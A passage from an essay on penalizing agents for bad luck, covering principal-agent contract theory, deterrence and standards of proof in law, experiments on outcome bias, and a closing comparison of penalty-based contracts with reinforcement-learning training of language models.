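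Limited funds can make it harder for lenders to forgive. A lender who has run out of money can't refinance a bad project, and a new lender knows less about the project and may find it unprofitable to step in. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that spreading credit over many lenders therefore discourages bad projects, though it also discourages good ones that are slow to pay off.

The principal may also do better by knowing less. Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that making information about an agent's performance easier to get can weaken his incentives, because it makes the principal's threats harder to believe. For example, an employer might threaten to dismiss any worker whose project fails. She may carry out the threat if she knows nothing else about him, but if she can easily find out that he is talented, she will keep him whether or not he worked hard.

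This is consistent with Hermalin and Katz, though it seems to contradict them, because the principal learns something different. In their model she sees effort, so she can treat a hard worker better than a shirker. Here she learns that the agent is talented, which gives her just as much reason to forgive him if he shirked.

Reputation can replace a binding promise if the principal hires often and agents hear how she treated the others. Suppose again that success is worth 50 more to her than failure. Replacing one agent's contract saves her 1. If later agents then expect the same treatment, she has to offer Fudenberg and Tirole's menu and loses 2 on every later project. She therefore keeps her word as long as she expects to go on hiring and doesn't discount the future too heavily. A principal who hires once, or who settles with each agent in private, doesn't have this reason to keep her word.

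When the penalty is a pay cut, the simplest protection is a short wait between the effort and the result, because the principal can gain by replacing the contract only during that wait. If a salesman's orders arrive the same day, she has almost no chance to make a new offer. Contracts for jobs with long waits are harder to protect, and in such jobs Fudenberg and Tirole expected defence contractors, whose equipment takes years to prove unreliable, to offer limited warranties.

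## Convicting to deter: the same logic in courts (1968 to now)

A legislature setting the penalty for an offence is in much the same position as the principal. It announces the penalty before anyone acts, it cannot watch everyone, and it wants people to choose to obey. If the penalty works, the people who still end up in court may be as blameless as the agent whose project failed through bad luck.

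Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends if he expects more utility from the offence than from anything else he could do with his time. If the offence is worth Y to him, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment costs him f, his expected utility from offending is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

The state can deter him by raising p or f. Raising p takes more police, judges and juries, but a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because the money just moves from the offender to everyone else. Suppose an offence brings in 1,000. Offenders lose 1,000 on average whether half of them are fined 2,000 or one in a hundred is fined 100,000. Both policies deter risk-neutral offenders equally, so under Becker's formula the state does best by pushing p towards zero and making f enormous. The case is stronger still if offenders dislike risk.

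Becker also gave reasons to stop short of this. Juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh, and society may dislike treating the offenders it catches so much worse than those it misses. The estimates available to him suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which in his model means they like risk.

In Becker's formula, only offenders risk conviction. If a court convicts a share r of offenders and a smaller share q of people who obeyed the law, offending raises a person's expected penalty by only (r − q)f, as in Mirrlees's scheme. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, note that in the standard model descended from Becker's, convicting the innocent harms deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. This is because raising q by one point reduces r − q as much as lowering r by one point.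 The equivalence fails if offenders still risk being mistakenly convicted of other people's crimes, as when a bank robber goes to prison for someone else's robbery.

### An authority that cannot see intent

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, studied offences that people can commit by accident, such as leaving income off a tax return. The authority sees the act but never learns whether it was deliberate. It announces in advance whether it will punish the act, and each person then decides whether to offend. Someone who decides to obey still commits the act by accident with probability α.

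| What happens | Value to society | Value to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys and has no accident | 4 | 3 |
| He obeys, has an accident and goes free | 3 | 4 |
| He obeys, has an accident and receives the penalty | 1 | 1 |
| He offends deliberately and goes free | 2 | 4 |
| He offends deliberately and receives the penalty | between 1 and 3 | 2 |

Rubinstein chose these numbers for illustration. If α is 10%, a person facing a strict authority gets 2.8 on average by obeying and 2 by offending, so he obeys. Facing a lenient one, he gets 3.1 by obeying and 4 by offending, so he offends. Society gets 3.7 on average from strictness and 2 from leniency, so it chooses strictness. The authority then punishes one person in ten, though none of them offended on purpose.

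Both sides would do better if the authority were lenient and people obeyed anyway, which would give society 3.9 and the individual 3.1. But leniency gives people a reason to offend deliberately. Rubinstein adds that a society that disliked punishing accidents strongly enough would make the act legal instead.

Rubinstein found a way around this problem for offences that a person could commit many times. The authority punishes an act only if the person's past rate of such acts is above α plus a small allowance, which shrinks as his record grows. With α at 10%, the allowance is about 5 percentage points after 100 periods and less than 1 point after 10,000. If the allowance never shrank, people could offend deliberately now and then and almost always escape punishment. If it shrank too fast, the authority would keep punishing law-abiding people forever. Under this rule, the authority punishes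 a law-abiding person only a finite number of times, and a person never gains by offending.

Here too, the principal can be lenient because there is a great deal of data. This leniency also depends on both sides caring only about their long-run averages, so that early mistakes don't count. Since nobody offends deliberately, the few penalties that remain still fall on people who had accidents. For crimes such as murder there is no long record to consult, and Rubinstein thought the law had to either risk injustice or weaken deterrence.

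### When every convicted person is innocent

Courts usually state their standard of proof as a probability of guilt. In American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which commentators often put at 90% or 95%. A small example shows what happens when a court applies such a standard and the penalty deters the offense.

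Suppose 10,000 farmers live along a river. Each could save 1,000 a year by dumping waste in the water, which would do 5,000 of damage. Inspectors visit every farm and find waste on the riverbank of 80% of the farmers who dump and, because the current sometimes carries it there, 2% of those who don't. The fine for dumping is 1,500. If the court fines every farmer with waste on his bank, a farmer who dumps expects to pay 1,200 to save 1,000, while an honest farmer expects to pay 30. Nobody dumps, so the 200 farmers the court fines are all innocent.

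Now suppose the court will fine a farmer only if it thinks he is more likely guilty than not. If it knows that nobody dumps, it acquits all 200, and the farmers, expecting this, all start dumping. The court is like Fudenberg and Tirole's principal, who insures the agent once she is sure that he worked. Waste on the bank is 40 times more likely if the farmer dumped, so the court will fine farmers for it only if at least one farmer in 41 dumps.

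| When the court fines a farmer with waste on his bank | Farmers who dump | Guilty farmers fined | Innocent farmers fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| If guilt is at least as likely as innocence | 244 | 167 | 167 |
| If the probability of guilt is at least 95% | 3,220 | 2,202 | 116 |

The last two rows assume that just enough farmers dump for the court to be willing to fine anyone, and that it fines about 85% of those with waste on their banks. At that rate, dumping and proper disposal cost a farmer the same. A larger fine would not reduce the number who dump, because that number depends only on the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, cites a 2006 model by Ezra Friedman and Abraham Wickelgren in which requiring a minimum probability of guilt likewise keeps crime above a certain level.

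Real jurors rarely know how many people offend. A juror who starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely would put the probability of guilt at 98% after hearing about the waste, and would convict an innocent farmer in good conscience. His ignorance makes the threat of conviction credible without the commitment that the principal needs.

Scaling the penalty to the probability of guilt doesn't solve the problem. Teichman (2018) describes a framework in which a defendant receives the full punishment multiplied by the probability that they deserve it. If nobody dumps, that probability is zero and so is the fine. With a full fine of 1,500, about 13% of the farmers would have to dump before the discounted fine was large enough to deter the rest. Holmström's formula avoids this because it uses the likelihood ratio, which stays the same however many people obey.

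### A standard of proof designed for deterrence

Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argues that a court whose purpose is to influence behaviour should not base its standard of proof on the probability of guilt. He considers two groups of people: those with an opportunity to do something harmful, and those with an opportunity to do something harmless that can look the same in court. Each person acts if his private benefit exceeds his expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities bring him to court and by the chance that the court then finds against him.

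If the court accepts slightly weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises for both groups. More people refrain from harmful acts, which is deterrence, and more people give up harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. In the river example, even an honest farmer faces an expected fine of 30, so he closes his farm if it is worth less than 30 a year to him.

In one of Kaplow's illustrations, accepting weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110, so if each act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 per act deterred. In another, the expected penalty for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each act discouraged. On these figures, deterring one harmful act would be worth discouraging up to 17 harmless ones.

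The best threshold is the point at which the gain from a little more deterrence equals the loss from a little more chilling. Let LR be the probability of the evidence if the act was harmful divided by its probability if the act was harmless, so that here, unlike l(x), a high ratio points to guilt. Kaplow's balance then implies that the court should convict when

LR > (d_B × n_B × s_B) / [d_H × n_H × (h − s_H)]

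The subscripts H and B stand for harmful and benign acts. The chance that an act comes to court is d, the number of people close to the point of changing their minds is n, the expected penalty is s, and the harm is h. In Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, the preponderance standard takes a similar form:

LR > P(B) / P(H)

P(B) and P(H) are the shares of harmless and harmful acts among the cases before the court. The first condition depends on how people would respond to a change in the standard, not directly on these shares, so the right standard could be much stricter or laxer than the preponderance rule.

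Kaplow shows that the share of convictions that are correct is a misleading measure of a legal system. A system that prevents almost every harmful act and discourages very few harmless ones will score terribly, because nearly all of its few convictions are mistakes. If police instead ticket parked cars at random and a judge upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin, nobody bothers to pay the meter. Every ticket then goes to someone who deserves it, so this useless system gets a perfect score.

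A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions. If it makes harmless acts much less risky, many more people will do them, and more innocent people will end up in court.

The probability of guilt does matter when a court or agency is trying to control what happens next. An agency deciding whether to license a nuclear plant needs to know whether this plant is dangerous, so it should consider both the prior probability and the stakes. In Kaplow's medical example, a patient is four times likelier to be healthy than ill and the test is uninformative. The doctor should still treat the patient if treating a healthy person does only a hundredth as much harm as treating an ill one does good. The same evidence can therefore justify suspending a licence without justifying a fine, or the reverse.

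### The ban on punishing the innocent

A retributivist would say that Kaplow leaves out whether the person deserves punishment, which is the only thing that entitles a court to punish. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a court must never punish a person merely as a means to someone else's good, and must find him guilty before considering whether punishing him would be useful. Many people who aren't Kantians agree that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* recounts that the English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and that Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred.

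Retributivists can accept a court that tries to convict only the guilty and sometimes fails, since every system makes mistakes. But the court in the first row of the table knows that all 200 farmers it fines are innocent. If 3,220 farmers had dumped waste, the same evidence against the same farmer would have justified the fine.

Defenders of deterrence reply that innocent people also suffer from crime. Kaplow quotes Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending individual rights, who thought the best system for a person was the one that minimised his expected unearned harm, whether from unjust punishment or from crime. Suppose the farmers share the damage to the river equally. Under the first rule, an honest farmer expects to lose 30 a year in mistaken fines. Under the second, he loses about 26 in fines and 122 in damage, and under the third, 26 in fines and 1,610 in damage. By Nozick's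 measure, the first rule is the best for him. A retributivist can accept these figures and still distinguish harm that the state inflicts on a person it knows to be innocent from harm that it fails to prevent.

Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), defend existing practice on different grounds. They say judges and juries mostly compare the two sides' stories, rather than work with numerical probabilities, and choose the one that makes the most sense. The criteria are how coherent a story is and how well it explains the facts and covers the evidence. The purpose is to find out what happened, and Allen and Stein think courts often succeed.

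They make three criticisms of Kaplow. His rule would require an essentially infinite amount of information. It also relies on the likelihood ratio alone, although under Bayes' theorem the posterior probability takes account of everything relevant. And he treats accidents, broken contracts and crimes alike, although the law already defines each kind of wrong by what the person knew when he acted, which achieves much of what Kaplow wants the standard of proof to achieve.

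The objection about information is serious, and Kaplow says that the quantities in his rule would be hard to measure. But he points out that applying the preponderance rule properly is about as demanding, since the court would have to know how many defendants are guilty, which depends on how people respond to the rule. The disagreement is mainly about what trials are for. The objection about Bayes' theorem is right if the court's job is to establish what happened. It has less force if the court's only aim is deterrence, because the farmers' incentives depend on how often each kind of farmer pays, whatever the court believes.

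### Rawls on judges and legislators

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls suggested that the two sides are answering different questions. A judge asks why a particular man should be in prison and looks back at what he did, such as robbing a bank. A legislator asks why we should have prisons at all and looks ahead to their effects, such as protecting people. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian, who judges by overall welfare, can justify the practice of punishment while forbidding judges to decide individual cases by the same test. Similarly, he argued, a person who could break any promise whenever that seemed best on the whole would not really be promising.

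This supports the principal who refuses to forgive. She chose the contract for its effects, but once the project has failed, she is no longer entitled to ask whether cutting this agent's pay does any good. The same reasoning explains why a judge should not reduce a penalty merely because the crime is over.

Rawls's distinction does less to justify fining the 200 farmers. He defined punishment as something the law does to a person because he has broken a rule, after a proper trial has established that he did. If the offence is dumping waste, a judge who knows that a farmer did not dump any has to acquit him, so the distinction counts against the fine. If the offence is having waste on one's riverbank, the farmer did break the rule, and the judge can fine him without finding anything false. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Rubinstein used the same term for his strict policy. But then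 the legislator, rather than the judge, has to explain why it is fair to fine people for something they could not prevent.

Rawls considered an imaginary institution that he called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent man when they think it would benefit society. He doubted that a utilitarian could justify it, because officials could easily abuse this power and the public would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. These worries apply less to the river rule, because it is public and applies to everyone, and nobody chooses which innocent farmers to fine. So Rawls shows why the river rule is better than framing people, but this doesn't make it fair to the farmers who pay.

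### What the worker agreed to

Punishing the worker is easier to defend because he accepted the terms. He sees the pay schedule before he starts, he can turn it down, and his average pay includes one unit for bearing the risk. When the project fails, he loses only money, and the employer can truthfully tell him that he worked hard and was unlucky. But his acceptance counts for less when his alternatives are poor, and a worker who would otherwise go hungry has hardly chosen the contract freely.

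The farmer did not sign anything, and he can avoid the risk only by giving up his farm. Under the original rule, the court also declares publicly that he dumped waste, which is false. Nobody pays him for the risk, though the state could. The 200 fines raise 300,000, or 30 for each farmer. If the state returned this money equally, the honest farmers would lose nothing on average, but they would still bear the risk.

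A prison sentence raises no money that could be handed back. Becker counted fines as nearly costless to society because someone receives the money, whereas imprisonment hurts the prisoner and costs everyone else as well. The argument that everyone is compensated in advance is therefore much weaker for serious crimes, where an innocent person has the most to lose.

Some philosophers look for consent in the offence itself. Carlos Nino argued in *A Consensual Theory of Punishment* (1983) that a person who knowingly and voluntarily commits a crime consents to losing his legal protection against punishment. This argument doesn't extend to the innocent, who did nothing that could count as consent.

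One could also argue that the farmers would have agreed to the rule if asked, since each expects to lose least under it. Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and cannot bind anyone. The expected loss is also an average, and some farmers would lose more. A farmer at a bend in the river where waste collects might face a 10% chance of a mistaken fine instead of 2%. He would expect to pay 150 a year, and a refund of 30 would not make up for it. An employer would have to offer him better terms or lose him, but a court can fine him without his agreement.

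Consent is most plausible when people choose a regulated activity and can leave it. Unlike a murder suspect, a company that applies for a licence to store chemicals has chosen its situation. It knows that it will pay for any leak, however careful it has been, and it can charge its customers for the risk.

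## Do people punish blameless agents? Experiments since 2007

An employer or a legislature can defend penalizing a blameless person by pointing to the people the penalty deters. Laboratory experiments can rule out this defence. The experimenter shows the punisher exactly what the other person chose, uses a coin or a die to determine the rest of the outcome, and pairs strangers who will not deal with each other again. The punisher then learns nothing about the choice from a bad result, and a penalty for it deters nobody.

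Cases from ordinary life are harder to interpret. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) cites research by Jenter and Kanaan, which found that shareholders vote out underperforming chief executives more readily when the whole industry is in a slump. But an executive may be partly responsible for how badly the slump hurt his firm. The shareholders have also lost money, which could affect their votes whether or not they blame him.

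### The choice and the coin toss

Gary Charness and David Levine ran an experiment in which workers could punish firms, described first in *The Road to Hell* (2004) and then in the published version, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007). A student playing a firm received $12 and paid a worker either $4 or $8. A coin toss then raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2. The worker, who knew both the firm's choice and the result of the toss, could do nothing, spend $1 to take $4 from the firm, or spend $1 to give it $4.

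A worker could therefore end up with $6 because a generous firm had bad luck or because a stingy one had good luck. In this version the toss did not affect the firm's money, so the generous firm was also left poorer than the stingy one. Charness and Levine ran a second version in which the firm started with $14 and the toss moved $2 between the two sides. Both routes to $6 then left the firm with $8. The two versions together used 244 students, and the 2004 paper gives these results:

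| Wage the firm chose | Coin toss | Worker's pay | Punished (first version) | Rewarded (first version) | Punished (second version) | Rewarded (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Bad | $2 | 25% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | Good | $6 | 19% | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | Bad | $6 | 3% | 39% | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | Good | $10 | 0% | 60% | 5% | 58% |

The blameless firms are those that chose $8 before the toss went against the worker. Across both versions, workers punished them in only 3 of 53 cases. Bad luck reduced the rewards these firms received, but the drop was statistically clear only in the second version, where the firm had just gained $2 at the worker's expense. Workers in that version may have thought the firm already had its reward.

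Luck mattered far more in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), an experiment in which Player 1 divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. On the selfish die, four faces gave her everything, one split the money equally and one gave it all to Player 2. The second die usually produced the equal split, and the third usually favoured Player 2. He could then add up to $9 to her money or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. The experimenters carried out his decision in only one game in ten, so that she had little reason to choose a fair die for fear of punishment. Before he learned her choice or the roll, Player 2 wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result.

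Thirty pairs played this game. On average, Player 2's response was $4.29 lower after a selfish roll than after an equal split from the same die, but only $1.47 lower when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Eleven of the 30 Player 2s responded to the roll alone, 14 to both the roll and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. The other five gave Player 1 $9 in every case.

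Some of that $4.29 has nothing to do with blame. Another 30 pairs used a single die with equal chances of all three results, so Player 1 had no choice. Player 2s still chose responses $2.17 lower after a selfish roll, apparently to even out the money. The remaining $2.12 was an extra penalty for an unlucky roll when Player 1 could influence the odds, and Player 1s who chose the fair die faced it too.

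Cushman and colleagues concluded that results matter more than intentions, and Charness and Levine concluded the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from the scale of the choices. In Charness and Levine's wage experiment, the firm's decision and the coin toss each moved the worker's pay by $4. In Cushman and colleagues' dice game, if the fair die had four equal-split faces, choosing the selfish die lowered Player 2's average share by $2.50, while a selfish roll lowered his actual share by $5. For each dollar of loss, Player 2s penalized the choice by about 59 cents and the roll by about 42 cents, not counting the amount that evened out the payoffs. Punishment was also free in the dice game, while workers in the wage experiment had to pay for it.

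### Blame for a lottery nobody took

Gurdal and colleagues removed the motive to even out the money. In their main experiment, with 304 economics students at the University of Minnesota, an agent chose for a principal between a sure amount and a lottery. In one round, the choice was between a certain $10 and an even chance of $20 or nothing. The experimenter then rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone, so the principal learned what the lottery would have paid even if the agent had chosen the sure amount.

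The principal next divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between her agent and a second agent picked at random, and she could keep none of it. The second agent was there to detect bad moods. A principal who was merely disappointed would give less to both, whereas one who blamed her agent would give less only to him. These are the average payments over ten rounds, estimated from the paper's regressions, beside the contract that Gurdal and colleagues derive for an agent who can investigate the options before choosing:

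| Agent's choice | Lottery | Paid to the agent | Paid to the other agent | Best contract for an agent who can investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount | Would have lost | $10.17 | $2.94 | Something |
| Sure amount | Would have won | $8.32 | $4.90 | Nothing |
| Lottery | Won | $12.24 | $1.96 | Something |
| Lottery | Lost | $4.22 | $6.82 | Nothing |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of blame, because the principal received the same sure amount in both. After adjusting for differences between rounds, Gurdal and colleagues found that an agent who chose the sure amount lost $1.67 if the lottery would have won. An agent who chose the lottery lost $4.42 if it failed. In both cases, the principal gave more to the other agent.

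Principals did reward sensible choices, paying the agent about 49 cents more for each extra dollar of expected value in his choice, whatever the die roll. But neither option required him to give up anything, so he could not show goodwill through a visible sacrifice, as Charness and Levine's generous firms could.

The result held when blame and praise cost money. In two further treatments, with 250 students and 25 rounds, the principal paid either a dollar or a third of a dollar for each dollar she gave. The penalty for choosing the sure amount when the lottery would have won shrank to $0.79 and $1.07 but remained statistically significant. It was somewhat larger after the tenth round.

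### A contract out of place, or a misjudged decision

Gurdal and colleagues explain this with a contract similar to Holmström's, in which pay follows the likelihood ratio. An agent choosing for someone else can investigate the options first, which takes effort nobody sees, or he can guess. If his pay depended only on which option he chose, he would guess, because investigating would not raise his pay. In their model, the best contract therefore pays him only when his choice turns out better than the alternative. The principal knows that an agent on this contract has investigated, but still does not pay him if an unlucky die roll makes his choice turn out worse.

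Both sides in the experiment can see the odds, so there is little to investigate. Gurdal and colleagues borrow the game theorist Roger Myerson's idea that people treat an unfamiliar situation as the nearest familiar one. Outside the laboratory, a risky venture that succeeds was probably more promising than it looked, so an agent who passed it over was probably inattentive. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a plain-language account of the research, calls blame an automatic emotional response that works like a contract because others can predict it. On this reading, the subjects bring a habit that is useful in ordinary life into a setting where it has no purpose.

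The model also predicts the ratio between the payments. An agent who guesses can always take the lottery or always take the sure amount, and the cheapest contract pays him the same on average either way. If the lottery wins one time in four, he must receive three times as much for picking a winning lottery as for avoiding a losing one, and if it wins three times in four, a third as much.

In the main experiment, the ratio fell as the odds of winning rose, as predicted. When principals spent their own money, the relationship was absent in one treatment and not quite significant in the other over all rounds. Gurdal and colleagues admit that the prediction looks odd, because it means paying agents more for choosing lotteries that were poor bets. They say relief at escaping a probable loss could produce the same pattern. Principals also paid substantial sums in the two cases where the contract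 pays nothing. They therefore paid more in the same cases as the contract does, but the differences in pay matched the contract only loosely.

Gurdal and colleagues expected principals to rely less on the old habit as they got used to the experiment. This did not happen over 25 rounds, which also counts against the habit explanation.

The rival reading is an older idea, outcome bias, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988. It is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it turns out well, even when the rater knows the outcome was due to chance. A principal with this bias would pay in the same order as the table, since she would think the agent had chosen badly whenever the other option did better. When Gurdal and colleagues asked principals how they felt about the agent's decision, the ratings rose and fell with the payments. Outcome bias and the habit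 reading, which treats blame as the emotion that enforces the contract, both predict this, so the main experiment cannot distinguish them.

The game with a single unloaded die cannot separate discipline from hindsight either. Player 1 had no choice, so Player 2 had no behaviour to discipline and no decision to misjudge. The written responses in the dice game are more informative because each Player 2 set out what he would do in all nine cases before any die was rolled, much as a principal writes a contract. His responses still depended on the results, which is hard to attribute to hindsight.

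A sharper test compares punishment with a response that doesn't discipline anyone. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, ran a two-dice version of the game with 117 students and $4 at stake. Some responders could add or take away up to $2. Others could only choose whether to play the next round with the same partner or a new one. If people mistakenly judge a choice by its result, the result should affect both decisions. If blame is a tool for changing behaviour, the result should affect punishment more than partner choice, because what a partner tried to do is the best guide to how he will act in future.

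| | Responded to the partner's choice of die | Responded to the roll | Responded to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could punish or reward (31 responders) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Could stay or leave (31 responders) | 24 | 8 | 3 |

The pattern favours the view that blame is a tool. Among responders who reacted to anything, 74% of those who could punish reacted to the roll, compared with 29% of those who could leave. With all responders included, the difference became significant only when Martin and Cushman added the answers that the other players gave when asked to imagine themselves as responders.

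The two groups also differed in how much their decisions mattered to them. Leaving affected a responder's own chances in the next round, while punishing was free and took effect only one time in twelve. People may judge more carefully when a mistake would hurt them, and a careful judge would give the roll less weight. A better test would give both decisions the same stakes.

Martin and Cushman explain punishment for accidents as teaching, since a person who learns that a result will cost him money may take more care to avoid it. This resembles the contract explanation, except that a contract influences behavior before the penalty rather than after it. They concede that the lesson is useless in their game, because a player who picked the fair die had already done the best he could. In a pilot study, they let responders meet the same partner again, so that a lesson could have been worth teaching,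 but responders almost never punished or rewarded and said they feared retaliation.

Experiments that hide nothing from principals give stronger evidence of outcome bias. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, let principals see the agent's effort, and luck still swayed their judgments. The best contract would ignore the result in this case, because the principal already knows the effort. The bias persisted when independent third parties made the judgments, so it does not come only from the principal's disappointment with her own earnings. It also persisted when principals could avoid learning about luck, because they chose to look. When agents controlled the information, they used it to reduce the punishments they received.

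*Good decision vs. good results*, an experiment on people who invest for others, is also hard to reconcile with the contract reading. Principals told the agent how much they wanted him to invest and could see whether he complied. They were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost. A contract meant to secure obedience would give the larger reward to the agent who complied. But being satisfied with an agent is different from paying him more, and a principal may be pleased with a windfall without thinking that the agent deserves credit for it.

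Some people may let luck affect how they judge agents because they think it fair, not because they mistake luck for effort or want to provide incentives. In *Do Supervisors Reward Observable Luck?*, middle-level supervisors let luck affect their evaluations of employees even though they could see that it was luck, and said this was fair. They punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck.

### What blaming luck does to effort

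When the principal can see effort, penalizing bad luck weakens the agent's reason to work. Suppose she fines every shirker 10 and no hard worker, so that working hard saves the agent 10. If luck sways her, and she lets off the luckiest fifth of shirkers and fines the unluckiest fifth of hard workers, working hard saves him only 6 on average. Brownback and Kuhn found that outcome bias weakens incentives in this way.

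In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (2018), Hoppe and Schmitz had 754 participants negotiate in pairs. When effort was hidden but pay could depend on the result, most pairs agreed on terms that made high effort worthwhile for the agent. This suggests that people can make the incentive large enough, but leaves open whether they would match pay to the likelihood ratio across many possible results.

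Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, studied how luck affects principals and agents who rely on goodwill. Each of 216 students played ten rounds as principal or agent, randomly re-paired each time. The principal offered a wage and asked for an effort between 0 and 14, and the agent then chose any effort e he liked, at a cost of e²/2. In two of the three treatments, the computer added a random whole number from −2 to 2 to his effort, and the principal earned 10 for each point of the total. She could then raise or lower his earnings by up to 50, paying a tenth of the change herself.

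When no random number was added to the agent's effort, wages and effort were well above what purely selfish players would choose. With one, both fell, agents met the requested effort less often, and principals earned less. Wages and effort fell about as much when the principal could see the effort and the random number separately as when she saw only the total. Principals who could see both still adjusted the agent's earnings according to the random number. Rubin and Sheremeta conclude that people return favours partly according to results, even when they know those results are due to luck. They compared whole treatments, however, so the experiment doesn't show how an individual agent reacts after losing money to bad luck.

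Rubin and Sheremeta's principals could not bind themselves in advance, so the experiment does not test Holmström's formula. If they could have, the random number would have done no harm. An agent who supplies an effort of 10 never produces a total below 8, so the principal could have promised to take 50 from anyone whose total was lower. An agent who cut his effort to 9 would save 9.5 in effort costs and lose 10 on average, and one who did nothing would save 50 and lose 50. As in the moving-support case, the threat would have cost hard workers nothing. But punishing costs the principal money, so once the round is over she has a financial reason not to carry out the threat.

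The prospect of losing a partner may motivate people better than a fine. When Martin and Cushman's responders could leave, 14 of 27 players chose the fair die, compared with 5 of 28 when responders could only add or subtract money. The fines were small and rarely applied, so this is weak evidence about punishment in general. But the experiment does show that a response based mainly on intentions can encourage good behaviour.

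Blame for bad luck may push agents towards worse decisions. Suppose a four-sided die determines the payoffs. Across its four faces, option A pays $11, $21, $31 and $41, and option B pays $20, $30, $40 and $10. A pays more on average and gives at least as good a chance of reaching any sum, but B pays more than A on three faces out of four. If the principal pays a bonus only when the agent's choice beat the alternative, B earns it three times as often. Moritz Loewenfeld's model predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to reward agents for inferior choices of this kind, according to a seminar notice from AMSE, the economics school in Marseille.

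Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned to test the prediction by letting principals award bonuses after seeing the results of both options, and to test whether agents anticipate the bias. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, registered a related experiment that varies how principals see events outside the agent's control and measures the effect on punishment and effort.

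## Penalties in AI training read as contracts (2018 to 2026)

Developers of language models also attach rewards and penalties to results. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program or another model grades each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The formula behind this adjustment also appears in Holmström's contract, but training differs from employment in ways that limit the comparison.

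### One identity, two uses

When effort can take any value, the agent's expected utility from pay is Σ f(x, a) u(s(x)), where f(x, a) is the probability of outcome x at effort a. If he works slightly harder, the payments stay the same and only the probabilities change, at the rate f_a(x, a). Multiplying and dividing by f(x, a) turns the effect on his utility into an average:

Σ f_a(x, a) u(s(x)) = Σ f(x, a) × u(s(x)) × [f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)] = E[utility from pay × score]

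The agent stops adding effort when this average equals his marginal cost of effort. In the repairman example, the average is 2μ/a² and the marginal cost is 2a, and both equal 1 at an effort of 1/2.

Let f(x, θ) be the probability that a model with parameter θ produces output x, and replace utility from pay with the reward r(x). The same steps show that a small increase in θ changes the expected reward at the rate E[r(x) × score]. A trainer can estimate this average from a sample of outputs. Ronald Williams based the REINFORCE algorithm on this estimate in 1992, and many methods of training language models descend from REINFORCE.

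The principal uses the identity to find payments under which the agent does best by choosing the effort she wants. In AI training, the trainer sets the rewards, and the algorithm uses the same identity to change the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model writes code and checks it half the time. Checked code passes the tests 80% of the time and unchecked code 40%, the same success rates as in the two-outcome project. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The score with respect to the rate of checking is 2 for a run where the model checked and −2 for a run where it did not. Trainers often subtract the average reward, here 0.6, to make the gradient estimate less noisy.

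| Run | Number in 100 | Reward minus average | Score | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, passed | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 32 |
| Checked, failed | 10 | −0.6 | 2 | −12 |
| Unchecked, passed | 20 | 0.4 | −2 | −16 |
| Unchecked, failed | 30 | −0.6 | −2 | 36 |

The contributions add up to 40, or 0.4 per run, which is how much checking raises the chance of passing. The algorithm therefore makes the model check more often. The ten runs that failed after checking correspond to the unlucky worker.

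### Where training differs from employment

A penalty in training changes the model itself, whereas a pay cut takes money from the unlucky worker but leaves him as he was. Each of those ten failures makes the model less likely to check, and so does each of the 20 unchecked runs that passed, so 30 runs in 100 have the wrong effect. Luck averages out over many runs, but a trainer who updates on a few at a time may teach the model to check less.

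Unlike employees, models also have no participation constraint, because they cannot leave. A worker would refuse a job that paid him less after every outcome, but the trainer can subtract 0.6 from every reward without effect. She doesn't have to compensate the model for risk either, since the algorithm responds only to average reward, as a risk-neutral agent would. Training therefore lacks the costs that limit penalties in Holmström's formula.

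Mirrlees's enormous penalties are still not useful in training, because they work as threats, and a training algorithm of this kind learns only from penalties that occur. With the cut-off of −3 from the normal example, a batch of 1,000 outputs, half from hard work and half from shirking, would contain fewer than one penalized output on average.

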